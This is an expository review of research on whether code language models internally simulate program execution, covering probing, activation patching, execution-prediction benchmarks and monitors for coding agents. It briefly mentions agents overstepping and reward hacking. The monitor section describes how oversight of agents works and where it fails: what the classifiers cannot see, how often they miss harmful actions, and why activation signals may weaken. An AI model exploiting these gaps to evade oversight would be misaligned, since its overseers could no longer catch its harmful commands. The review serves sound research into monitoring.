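# Do Code Models Simulate Program Execution Internally, and Can Monitors Use It?

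## What it would mean for a model to simulate a program

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and much of the text they now read and write is computer code. Unlike prose, code can be run by a machine, with exact effects that anyone can check. A programmer can often work out the effects of a short program without a computer by following the variables line by line. Whether language models do anything similar internally is an open question (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*). This matters in practice because models now work as coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, and anyone who supervises such an agent would like to know what a command will do before it runs.

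Take a program of five lines:

```python
a = 2
b = a + 3
for i in range(2):
    b = b * a
print(b)
```

A Python interpreter sets `a` and `b`, goes round the loop twice (with `i` equal to 0 and then 1) and prints 20. Written out by hand, the run looks like this:

| Step | Line executed | a | b | i | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
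| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 (loop ends) | 2 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 (prints 20) | 2 | 20 | 1 | end |

The program state at one moment of the run is the values of all variables and the place reached in the code. The place is included because the variables hold the same values after steps 6 and 7, yet the interpreter goes to line 3 in one case and to line 5 in the other. The whole table is the execution trace. Jin and Rinard (2024) explain in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* that one standard way to define what a program means, in programming-language theory, is to collect its traces over all possible inputs. In the strict sense, then, a model simulates the program if it passes through states like these on its way to 20.

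### Where the simulation could happen

A language model does not receive the program as lines. Software first cuts the text into tokens, short strings such as `range` or `(`, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of one layer as a sum:

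$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on one token position at a time, transforms the information at that position. Each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. The value of that vector at one token and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, which produces one new token.

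Suppose someone shows the model the five lines and asks for the output without letting it write out intermediate steps. Any work the model does on the loop must then happen within its fixed number of layers. If `range(2)` is changed to `range(200)`, the trace grows from 8 steps to 404, but the number of layers stays the same.

A model can also keep track of a program's state in its written reasoning. For example, it can write that `b` starts at 5, becomes 10 and then becomes 20. Each token it writes is input to later forward passes, so the text serves as memory. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, distinguishes this written state from the latent state in a model's activations and from the state that an outside tool, such as a Python interpreter, maintains.

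The two places are connected, because forward passes also produce the written tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment that copies hidden states from written-out reasoning into runs where the model has to answer at once. On average, 17% of these states recovered the answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models. Some of the hidden states produced during written reasoning evidently contain a result that the model can use when it answers directly. Still, a correct written trace doesn't prove that the same model can track the program without writing out the steps.

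### Three accounts of what happens inside

In the most literal account, the model updates the program's state step by step, so its hidden states hold 5, then 10, then 20 at successive layers or tokens. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a pure version in which the state after step *t* first appears at layer *t*, so each additional step requires another layer.

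A model could also reach the right answer by a different computation. In the example, it could notice that the loop multiplies by `a` twice, work out 2 × 2 = 4, and then 5 × 4 = 20, without ever computing the intermediate value 10. Such shortcuts can be exact. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) can replicate any finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of possible states, using far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. Li and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the model combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so that eight updates take three rounds. Whether to call this simulation is partly a matter of taste, but someone who wants to read `b` halfway through the loop may find that the model never computed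 it.

On the sceptical account, models rely on association with familiar code. Asperti and colleagues call the ability of coding models to maintain a notion of program state surprisingly robust, but hold that it is "not grounded in a genuine internal simulation of execution". Programmers declare, update and use variables in regular ways, and loops and conditionals follow stable templates. A model that has learned these regularities can continue a program as if it were tracking a machine's state, while only reproducing "the linguistic footprints of state transitions". On this view, the ability should fail when code departs from the templates. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) similarly attributes much of the coding ability of language models to pattern matching and memorization.

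Asperti and colleagues also accept that transformers can in principle represent and update structured information. They attribute current models' shortcomings to training, which rarely supervises the intermediate states, and they grant that these models have a "distributed, soft, and probabilistic" internal state. These concessions narrow the dispute considerably. A soft state that gives the right value of `b` on most programs would be enough for many practical uses, whether or not it counts as simulation.

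We can test the association account by changing the code or its rules and checking how the models' answers change. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language and then swapped the meanings of its operators. If `+` meant subtraction in the five-line program, `b` would start at −1 and end at −4, and a model that still answered 20 would be relying on the usual meaning of `+`. Across eleven leading models of 2025, accuracy was as high as 90% under the normal rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with swapped meanings and more complex programs. In a milder test reported in *RepoReasoner* (2026), every model did worse on code that had been rewritten without changing its logic.

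Familiarity clearly helps, but these results don't show that models rely on it alone. A mechanism that updated program state but had learned to add whenever it met `+` would also fail the swap test. The dependence on surface form also varies between models. When Spiess and colleagues altered programs and inputs, open reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family kept a steady if modest accuracy (38% to 67%), while GPT-5.2 was brittle. No test of final answers can distinguish step-by-step updating from an exact shortcut, because both produce the same output.

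Telling these possibilities apart requires looking inside the model. If the model updates step by step, the value 10 should be present before the value 20, and replacing the 10 with 12 should make the model print 24. A model that takes the shortcut above should hold a 4 in place of the 10. If the answer comes from association, neither number need be present, and errors should depend more on how unusual the code looks than on how long it runs. For a sequence of *T* updates, Li and colleagues predict the fraction of positions at which the correct state is readable at layer *l*. The fraction should be *l*/*T* if the model updates step by step, which grows linearly with depth, and 2^*l*/*T* if it combines updates in pairs, which doubles at every layer.

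### Reading a hidden state and changing it

The usual instrument for reading is the linear probe, a simple classifier. To find out whether a model holds the value of `b`, a researcher runs the model on many programs, saves the hidden state *h* at a chosen token and layer, and labels each one with the true value from a real run. The probe learns a matrix *W* and a vector *c* that turn the hidden state into a guess:

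$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h + c)$$

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities over the possible values. The researcher then measures accuracy on programs that played no part in the fitting.

A good score may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn, so a common check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, does this for probes on five layers of a model that works as an agent. If a probe does as well on shuffled labels as on real ones, its score is not evidence about the model. Jin and Rinard noticed that this check misses one possibility. The hidden states might hold only a record of the program's text, and the probe might learn from the correct labels how to interpret it. Shuffling cannot detect this, because it destroys the structure that an interpreter would exploit. So they kept the model's hidden states,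 gave the commands new meanings (turn right became turn left, and so on), recomputed the traces and fitted new probes. If the states held only the text, the probes should have done equally well with either set of meanings, but the new probes did worse.

A failed probe is less informative than a successful one. According to the consensus described in *Excess Separability* (2026), failure shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property at the location probed.

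For yes-or-no properties, researchers usually report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward hacking (passing a test or grader by a shortcut instead of doing the task), writes AUC as a count over such pairs. Suppose three cheating runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The cheating run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the detector's AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

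A monitor with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms if harmful cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are harmful, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also blocks a tenth of the harmless ones. It blocks 108 commands in total, and 99 of them are harmless.

Even a probe that survives every control shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, small networks of an older type, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help with the task. Then they trained a probe, slightly more flexible than a linear one, to tell past from present in other sentences. It was right about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For one encoder, the probe's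 accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same encoder was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. In encoders that started with random vectors, accuracy on tense dropped to between 60% and 63%.

The same thing can happen with code. If the program also had a line `c = 7` and never used `c` again, a probe might well find the 7 in the hidden states after the last line, even though it has no bearing on the 20. Likewise, the value 10 could be in a hidden state as a by-product while the model gets its answer some other way.

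Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on the original program (the clean run) and on a copy that begins with `a = 3`, for which the answer is 54. Then comes a third run, again on the altered copy, but with one hidden state overwritten by its counterpart from the clean run. If the output moves from 54 towards 20, the later layers make use of something in that hidden state. Li and colleagues express the shift as a fraction:

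$$\text{restored share} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here *D* is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the altered answer. A result near 1 means the patch restored the clean answer, and a result near 0 means it had no effect.

Overwriting a whole hidden state changes everything encoded in it, not only the value of `b`. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower version that swaps only the part of the vector that the probe reads. They also describe the reverse experiment, which deletes that part, but warn that an unchanged output doesn't prove the part was unused, because the model may have relied on a second copy of the information elsewhere.

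A value is *recoverable* if a probe can read it from a hidden state, and *used* if changing it changes the output. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure a property between these two, whether the model can decode the answer from a hidden state. They move the state into a prompt with the program removed and let the model's remaining layers try to produce the answer. In most of their programs, the answer becomes recoverable no later than it becomes decodable. Success shows that the later layers *can* turn the state into an answer, but not that they did so in the original run.

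### What a monitor of a coding agent can look at

A monitor is a program or model that checks an agent's work and can raise an alarm or block an action. People do this job poorly when there are many actions to check. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how much a monitor's judgment depends on what it can see. A user asks for a project to be cleaned and recompiled, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The tool `make` follows recipes in a file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the `clean` recipe deletes only `build/`, which `make` can regenerate, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history.

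Many monitors read text, such as the code, the command or the conversation so far. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, passes shell commands to a classifier. According to Wu and colleagues, this classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs. Anthropic reports that it misses 17% of real actions in which the agent oversteps. A monitor that reads only the command cannot tell the two workspaces apart, because its input is the same in both. One that also reads the agent's written reasoning may do better if the agent looked at the Makefile and wrote down what it found.

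An activation monitor reads the hidden states of the model that writes the code. The detector of Jiang and colleagues works this way, and because the model computes these states anyway, the detector can score an answer before the agent has finished it. Recoverable information can be enough for this purpose. Barez and colleagues point out that a detector needs a signal to be present but need not explain how the model works. However, if the model does not depend on the signal, further training could weaken the signal without visibly changing what the model does.

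An effect-predicting monitor is a model that reads the proposed command and states what would happen. It relies on the ability to simulate programs more than any other kind of monitor does, and a second model usually does the simulating. Wu and colleagues object that the effect emulated by one such system, ToolEmu, is only what the model expects the call to do. Better simulation would answer part of that objection, but it would not help a monitor that has not seen the files the command depends on, such as a Makefile.

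A trial run avoids the need to simulate a command by running it in an isolated copy of the workspace. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, executes the command there, and gives a separate model a short report of the files changed, the protected files read and the connections attempted. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Restoring it cannot recover data that has left the container, so Caper keeps outbound network access off. Caper also observes only what happens during the run, so if a command plants code that will start at the next commit, the separate model still has to predict from the changed files what that code would do.

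## How well models predict what a program will do

The most direct way to test whether a model can follow a program is to show it the code and an input, ask for the output, and check the answer by running the code. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) at Google tried this in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, using a general-purpose language model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The test programs were short Python functions, simple enough for a beginner. The prompt contained some combination of the function's code, a brief English description of it, and two examples of inputs with their outputs. The model had to produce the output for a third input.

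The model gave the right answer 16.4% of the time when it had only the code, 27.2% when it had only the two examples, and 28.8% when it had both, the best result of any combination. A model that could execute the code should have done better with the code than with the examples, because only the code fully determines the answer. Austin and colleagues concluded that their model was in some sense not really reading the source. Yet the same model could write a working solution to 59.6% of such problems when given 80 attempts at each.

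Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, turned the test into a standard benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and paired with one input. In the output-prediction task, the model completes a line such as `assert f("xxxxaaee") == ??`. In the input-prediction task it sees the output instead, and any input that produces this output counts as correct. A coding model, Code Llama 34B, generated the functions. The researchers then filtered out heavy arithmetic and long runs, so that a good programmer could solve each one in a minute or so without taking notes. Here is one of them, slightly shortened:

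```python
def f(s):
    s = s.rstrip("a")
    return s.rstrip("e")
```

The call `rstrip("a")` removes any `a`s at the end of a string. Given `"xxxxaaee"`, it removes nothing, because the string ends in `e`. The second call, `rstrip("e")`, then removes the two `e`s, which leaves `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, which would be correct if the two calls ran in the opposite order.

Overall, GPT-4 correctly predicted 63% of outputs when it answered directly and 81.9% when it wrote out the steps first. Even with written steps, it made certain errors every time, such as treating 6173 as smaller than 1000. Spiess and colleagues later ran the benchmark on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both scored about 99%, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models. More recent benchmarks use longer programs, test whether models can predict what happens partway through a run, or change the inputs.

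### Longer runs and intermediate states

For *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these, 340 come from programming contests, 30 come from textbook algorithms, and 30 are different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs.

Each case produces four tasks. In the first two, the model gets the same source code and must predict the final output, one with a short-running input and the other with a longer-running input. For the other two, the researchers added a few lines to the program so that, on the longer-running input, it stops and prints selected variables, either partway through a loop or immediately after the loop ends. The models could not run code or use other tools, and they started each task in a fresh session. Only exact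 answers counted.

One case is a contest solution that reads a string `S` of zeros and ones. Its core is equivalent to this loop:

```python
ans, cnt0, cnt1 = 0, 0, 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "1":
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
    ans = ans + dp1
print(ans)
```

The short input is `00110`. Over five iterations, `dp1` takes the values 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the program prints 9. The long input is `01` repeated 501 times, so the loop runs for 1,002 iterations, and the program prints 251502. The task inside the loop is to give the values of `ans`, `cnt1` and `dp1` after 501 iterations (63250, 500 and 500). The task after the loop is to give their final values (251502, 2 and 2).

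A model that noticed the pattern in the long input could answer every question about the 1,002-step run after working through about eight iterations. `dp1` runs 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6, 2 and so on. The first `01` adds 2 to `ans`, the second adds 4 and the third adds 6, so the total after *m* pairs is *m*(*m* + 1). For 501 pairs, that gives 501 × 502 = 251,502. The value inside the loop comes from 250 complete pairs and one more zero, which give 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250.

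The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and three Chinese models in seven settings that differ in how much the model reasons before it answers. The table gives the percentage of completed answers that were correct.

| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
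| gpt-5.6-sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| glm-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| qwen3.8-27b, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| qwen3.8-27b, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The four settings with high reasoning have fairly similar scores on short runs. The gaps are wider on longer runs and wider still on intermediate states, where qwen3.8-27b scores about a quarter as high as gpt-5.6-sol. Part of the drop on the state tasks comes from the format, which requires every requested variable to be correct. In the example, a model could correctly give `ans` as 251502 and still fail because it gave the wrong `cnt1`.

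The cleanest evidence about longer runs comes from 2,397 pairs of answers that used the same Python program and model setting but different inputs. Moving to the longer input changed 528 right answers to wrong ones and 147 wrong answers to right ones. These counts were 339 and 26 for the settings with high reasoning and 189 and 121 for the others, so run length had much less to do with whether the other settings succeeded. A longer input can also lead the program down other branches and produce larger numbers or a longer answer, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the number of steps alone.

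On the NetworkX routine, which solves a network-flow problem, gpt-5.6-sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 tasks, none of them about intermediate state, and the other six settings answered none. One routine cannot represent library code in general, but these results are a reason not to apply the 93% to everything an agent might run. However, stronger models have come out since these tests, so the table probably understates what the best current models can do.

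### What turning reasoning off isolates

Over all four tasks, gpt-5.6-sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning; deepseek-v4-pro scored 63.8% and 8.6%, and qwen3.8-27b scored 39.4% and 6.3%. Each model had the same programs, inputs and grading at both settings, so the difference must come from what the model does between reading the program and answering. For models of this kind, most of the ability to predict execution depends on text they generate before answering.

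The lower score does not measure what a model can do in a single forward pass. For gpt-5.6-sol, the lower setting was the provider's minimal reasoning, which may still include some reasoning. Any answer longer than one token also takes several forward passes, so a model that has written `{"ans":63250,` has had several more passes to work out `cnt1`. The graders also accepted correct answers that broke the required format, so a model could write out a few steps in its answer.

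The higher score doesn't measure only step-by-step simulation either. A model with room to reason can list all 1,002 iterations, or it can list eight, derive the formula *m*(*m* + 1) and multiply. Providers also define their reasoning settings differently and allow different amounts of computation, so comparing the size of the gap across models means little.

Writing out the steps before answering helps only if the model can carry them out reliably. In an older comparison, Gu and colleagues changed only the prompt. Asking for written steps raised GPT-4's score on output prediction by about 19 points but did not improve the score of the smaller Code Llama 13B. The weaker models got many functions right when they answered directly but wrong when they wrote out the steps first.

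With little or no reasoning, the strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, still gave the exact output for 46.2% of short runs, mostly of hard contest programs. It did worse at predicting what a program will do partway through, scoring 7.8% and 12.6% on intermediate states. A monitor that must judge commands quickly, without letting a model reason at length, would have to rely on predictions about this accurate.

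### Did GPT-5 skip the intermediate steps?

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between how well models predict outputs and how well they predict intermediate states. Its benchmark includes 255 working solutions to 60 programming problems and 243 questions about values in the middle of a run. A model passes a problem only if it predicts the output of every solution on every test input, a measure called strict output consistency. When GPT-5 was not asked to write out its steps, it scored 84.62% on this measure but answered only 18.96% of the intermediate questions correctly. When the prompt asked it to work step by step, it answered 64.93% of those questions correctly. Gao and colleagues call the result without written steps "superficial execution", meaning that the model gets the output right without correctly working out the states that lead to it.

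One sample question concerns a function that multiplies each element of a list by a factor, adds the previous element and keeps the last digit. For the list `[1, 5, 9]` and the factor 2, the model has to give the new value of the second element when the loop reaches it. The answer is 1, the last digit of 5 × 2 + 1. Language models wrote such questions from real execution traces, with instructions to choose the most error-prone step, and human experts checked them. This makes the questions harder than if the steps were chosen at random, but a model that predicts the final list correctly should be able to answer this one.

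Other models' scores make this reading even harder to accept. On the same questions, also without being asked for written steps, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4.5 and Claude 3.7 all scored between 61% and 68%. Claude 3.7 answered 61.90% of the intermediate questions correctly, but it predicted every output correctly for only about 67% of the solutions, compared with 95% for GPT-5. Taken at face value, these scores mean that Claude 3.7 tracks program state three times as well as GPT-5 but is clearly worse at predicting the program's output. OpenAI's o3 shows the same pattern as GPT-5, with 83.52% on outputs and 9.73% on intermediate questions. Both are reasoning models, which normally reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so their low scores don't cleanly measure how well they predict without reasoning first.

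The output prompt tells the model to complete an assertion with the function's output. If the wording was similar here, it seems more likely to me that the prompt didn't match the question than that the model lacked the ability.

Gao and colleagues print that prompt but not the one they used for questions about intermediate values, so this remains a guess. A model that gave the final output when asked for an intermediate value would fail nearly every time.

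Spiess and colleagues measured how much the wording of a prompt can affect scores. They gave models inputs that make a program crash, using the original CRUXEval prompt, which asks for an output value and doesn't mention errors. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in 14.77% of cases. When they added an instruction and an example about errors, its score rose to 80.58%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 48.56% to 98.20%. The scores with the original prompt mostly reflected how the models interpreted the task.

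CoRE's other results are easier to accept. Even with written steps, the best models missed about three in ten of the intermediate questions. Models also tended to do best on code written by models from their own family, which suggests that familiar style helps. OpenAI's models, for instance, scored 98.18% on solutions that OpenAI models had written.

### Changing the input, the code or the prompt

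A model that has learned a benchmark's published answers should score lower on new inputs to the same programs. Spiess and colleagues generated ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions by altering the original input while keeping its type. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.12% on the original inputs to 79.61% on the new ones. Scores barely changed for GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model (96.78% to 96.61%), and for Gemini 3 Pro (99.10% to 99.36%).

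The new inputs were not the only change that had this effect on GPT-5.2:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1 |
| Inputs | 79.6 |
| Code structure, same behaviour | 76.4 |
| Variable names | 75.8 |
| Prompt wording, original inputs | 76.2 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where GPT-5.2 received the original programs and inputs with only a reworded prompt and did no better than on altered material. The new wording told it to consider types and errors, and in about 4% of cases it wrongly predicted an error where it had previously been right, so part of that drop has a separate cause. Every change led to roughly the same score, which makes the 99% the unusual result. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had seen the benchmark in its published form, and its real ability under these conditions was between 76% and 80%. Spiess and colleagues instead describe the model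 as brittle. The models ran on their providers' default settings, which can differ in how much reasoning they allow, so the comparison with GPT-5 Nano may partly reflect those defaults.

Spiess and colleagues also counted the programs on which a model got every input right. GPT-5.2 did so on 56% of programs, which they take as a sign of weak understanding. But if its errors had fallen at random across inputs, the share would have been only about 10% (0.796 to the tenth power). The errors were concentrated in certain programs. GPT-5.2 had a method that worked for every input tested on more than half of the programs, and Gemini 3 Pro had one for 97%, which memorized input-output pairs can't explain.

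### Predicting the path and redirecting it

A person reviewing a script often wants to know both what it will do this time and which inputs would reach a particular branch, such as one that deletes files. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) test models on both questions with a benchmark called DexBench. Each of its 445 items pairs two tasks on the same Python function. In the forward task, the model lists exactly which lines run for a given input. In the backward task, the model changes that input so that the program reaches a branch it missed before.

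Claude Sonnet 4 did best among 13 models. On the simplest programs, from CRUXEval, its first answers were right 91.9% of the time on the forward task and 94.3% on the backward task. On the most complex set, PythonSaga, its forward score fell to 59.6%, but its backward score was still 91.5%. The open model Llama-3.3-70B got none of the forward tasks on PythonSaga right but solved 51.1% of the backward ones. The forward task is stricter because a single wrong line makes the answer wrong, while the backward task accepts any input that reaches the branch. Still, a model can often find an input that triggers a branch when it can't list every line of an ordinary run.

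Hasanov and colleagues argue that success on both tasks together is a better sign of causal understanding than success on either, but their results give some reason to doubt this. If a model used one internal simulation for both tasks, getting the first right should make it more likely to get the second right on the same program. For the strongest models, it hardly does. If Claude Sonnet 4's successes on the two tasks were independent, its joint score on PythonSaga would be 54.5%, and its actual joint score is 55.3%. For GPT-5 Mini, the expected score is 30.0% and the actual score is 29.8%. The models may use different methods for the two tasks, or their remaining errors may be incidental. The researchers' review of failures supports the second explanation to some extent, because it found many skipped lines, misread instructions and empty responses. It also found substantive errors, such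 as Claude Sonnet 4 confusing the Python methods `split()` and `splitlines()`.

### From functions to repositories

Coding agents mostly work in repositories, where one command can run code from many files. In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) ran tests in 12 real Python repositories and turned records of the runs into 480 questions. Some are about a single run, such as what values three variables have when a function returns. Others are about a whole set of tests, such as the smallest and largest number of times a loop ran.

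The best of five models answered 37.71% of the questions correctly. The models did comparatively well on behaviour within one function and worst on tracing where values come from and where the program uses them, where a leading model scored 6%. The researchers read the strongest model's 299 wrong answers and judged that 93% were misunderstandings of the program rather than formatting slips or small numerical errors. Common mistakes included adding steps that never ran and generalizing from a few tests to the whole set.

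They also changed the inputs behind 52 questions. GPT-5.4 fell from 100% on the originals to 43.1% on the new versions. That drop overstates how much harder the new questions were, because GPT-5.4 had already answered the originals correctly and its answers had helped guide the search for harder versions. Gemma4 and GPT-OSS, which were not used in the search, fell from 47–48% to 24.1%, which is a fairer estimate.

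### Shortcuts or simulation with limited capacity

These failures have two main possible explanations. Models may rely on shortcuts, such as recognizing a familiar algorithm, and fail when the shortcut doesn't apply. Or they may simulate the program but lose track when there is too much to follow.

The simplest version of the second reading makes a prediction that can be checked. Suppose a model works through a run step by step with the same small chance of a slip at each step, and let *s* be its chance of finishing without one. Doubling the number of steps turns *s* into *s*², and the odds of an error grow by the factor

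$$\frac{(1-s^2)/s^2}{(1-s)/s} = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

which is always at least 2. When Chen and colleagues fitted 8,721 Python predictions, allowing for the type of task, the model setting and the size of the program state, the odds of an error grew by a factor of only 1.05 per doubling (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11). The fit mixes settings with and without reasoning and compares different programs, some of which have long runs made of easy steps, and this would weaken the relationship. Even so, the figure is a long way from 2.

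The state tasks suggest the same conclusion. A model that simulates a loop has to compute the intermediate states before the final one, so it should do at least as well on the state inside the loop as on the state after it. With minimal reasoning, gpt-5.6-sol did worse inside the loop, with 30 of 400 answers correct, compared with 47 of 400 after it. These counts are small, and final values are sometimes simpler (in the example, both are 2 at the end and 500 halfway through). Still, we would expect this result from a model that recognizes what a loop is for and derives the final state from that.

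Other evidence points to limited capacity. Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models, whose average accuracy fell from 58.5% on runs with at most one decision (a loop or branch condition that the program evaluates) to 33.7% on runs with more than 27, though Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not decline. Models also find it much harder to give every step than to give only the result. When Thimmaiah and colleagues required a complete execution trace under formal rules, only a handful of the eleven models they tested got any right, and the best reached 35%.

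In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model fails because it can't find a shortcut or because it makes mistakes when using one. They gave gpt-5.6-sol a correct rule for each of 12 difficult programs, such as a recurrence that describes what the loop does. If finding a shortcut were the problem, the rules should have helped a great deal, but they raised the score only from 24 to 26 correct answers out of 36 in one version of the test and left it at 24 in the other. In some of the failures, the model stated the rule correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake, misread the input or lost track of a value.

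Both readings are probably right, depending on how much the model can reason before it answers. With room to reason, strong models have methods that carry over to new inputs, and many of their errors come from slips in applying them. Training can also improve their predictions considerably. Chen and colleagues report that adding execution traces to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. With little or no reasoning, the evidence suggests that models use shortcuts, but it is limited because they get so few intermediate states right.

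## How a model looks up the value of a variable

To simulate a program, a model must at least change a variable's value when a line updates it and find that value when a later line needs it. Finding the value is easier to study separately. In the program `a = 3`, `b = a`, `c = b`, for example, there is no arithmetic and no variable changes after its assignment, so a model asked for `c` only has to get from `c` to `b`, from `b` to `a`, and from `a` to 3. Each of these steps is called a hop.

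### A model trained only on assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on programs of this kind. Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 assign a digit or an earlier variable to a one-letter variable, and the last asks for a value. The answer is one to four hops away. A shortened program could look like this:

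```
b = 8
k = 2
q = b
m = k
z = q
r = b
#z:
```

The answer is 8. The lines with `k` and `m` form a separate chain, and `r = b` is a side branch. Both are distractors. In early versions of the task, models could succeed by picking the number at the end of the longest chain, so the researchers made sure programs contained several long chains.

The model has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it had never seen other code or text. Its accuracy rose in two jumps:

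| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answers with a digit, but more or less guesses which one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Favours the numbers on lines 1 and 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises from 56% to over 99% | Follows the chain |

Favouring early lines works because line 1 always assigns a number (there is no earlier variable to refer to), and a chain that starts early has more lines left to extend it. In the middle phase, the model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. It could therefore answer more than half of all questions without following any references. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same phases. The final model got more than 99.9% of unseen programs right. A model trained without a tenth of the variable–digit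 combinations did about as well, so memorized pairs can't explain the result.

### One chain through the layers

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the trained model follows a chain. They took a run in which the chain started with, say, 5 instead of 8, copied its hidden states into the original run one token and one layer at a time, and noted which copied states changed the answer to 5.

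They also patched individual attention heads. Each layer of this model has eight heads, and each head chooses separately which earlier tokens to copy information from. For the chain that leads from `z` to 8, the results combine into roughly this route:

| Layers | Token that carries the 8 | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
| up to 6 | `8` in `b = 8` | – |
| 6 to 7 | `b` in `q = b` | 6.5 and 7.7 |
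| 7 to 9 | `q` in `z = q` | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| by 10 | `z` in `#z:` | mainly the same three |
| 11 | the final `:` | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6. The researchers averaged over many programs, so the layers are approximate for any single program. The model produces its answer at the final colon. Head 8.3 takes part in more than one hop, so the model does not have a separate head for every position in a chain.

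A variable's value always becomes available to the right of the equals sign. Information in this kind of model flows only from left to right, so when the model processes the `q` in `q = b`, it does not yet have information about what `q` will be. The `b` is the first token where the model can have information about both `q` and what it is assigned.

To copy the value of `b` in `q = b`, the model has to find the line that assigned `b`. Wu and colleagues found that the hidden state to the right of an equals sign encodes the name on the left of the sign and the number assigned to that name, each in a separate part of the vector. The model behaved as predicted in 92% of cases when they swapped only the number part between two programs, and in 87% when they swapped only the name part. Later attention heads can therefore search for the name and copy the number stored with it.

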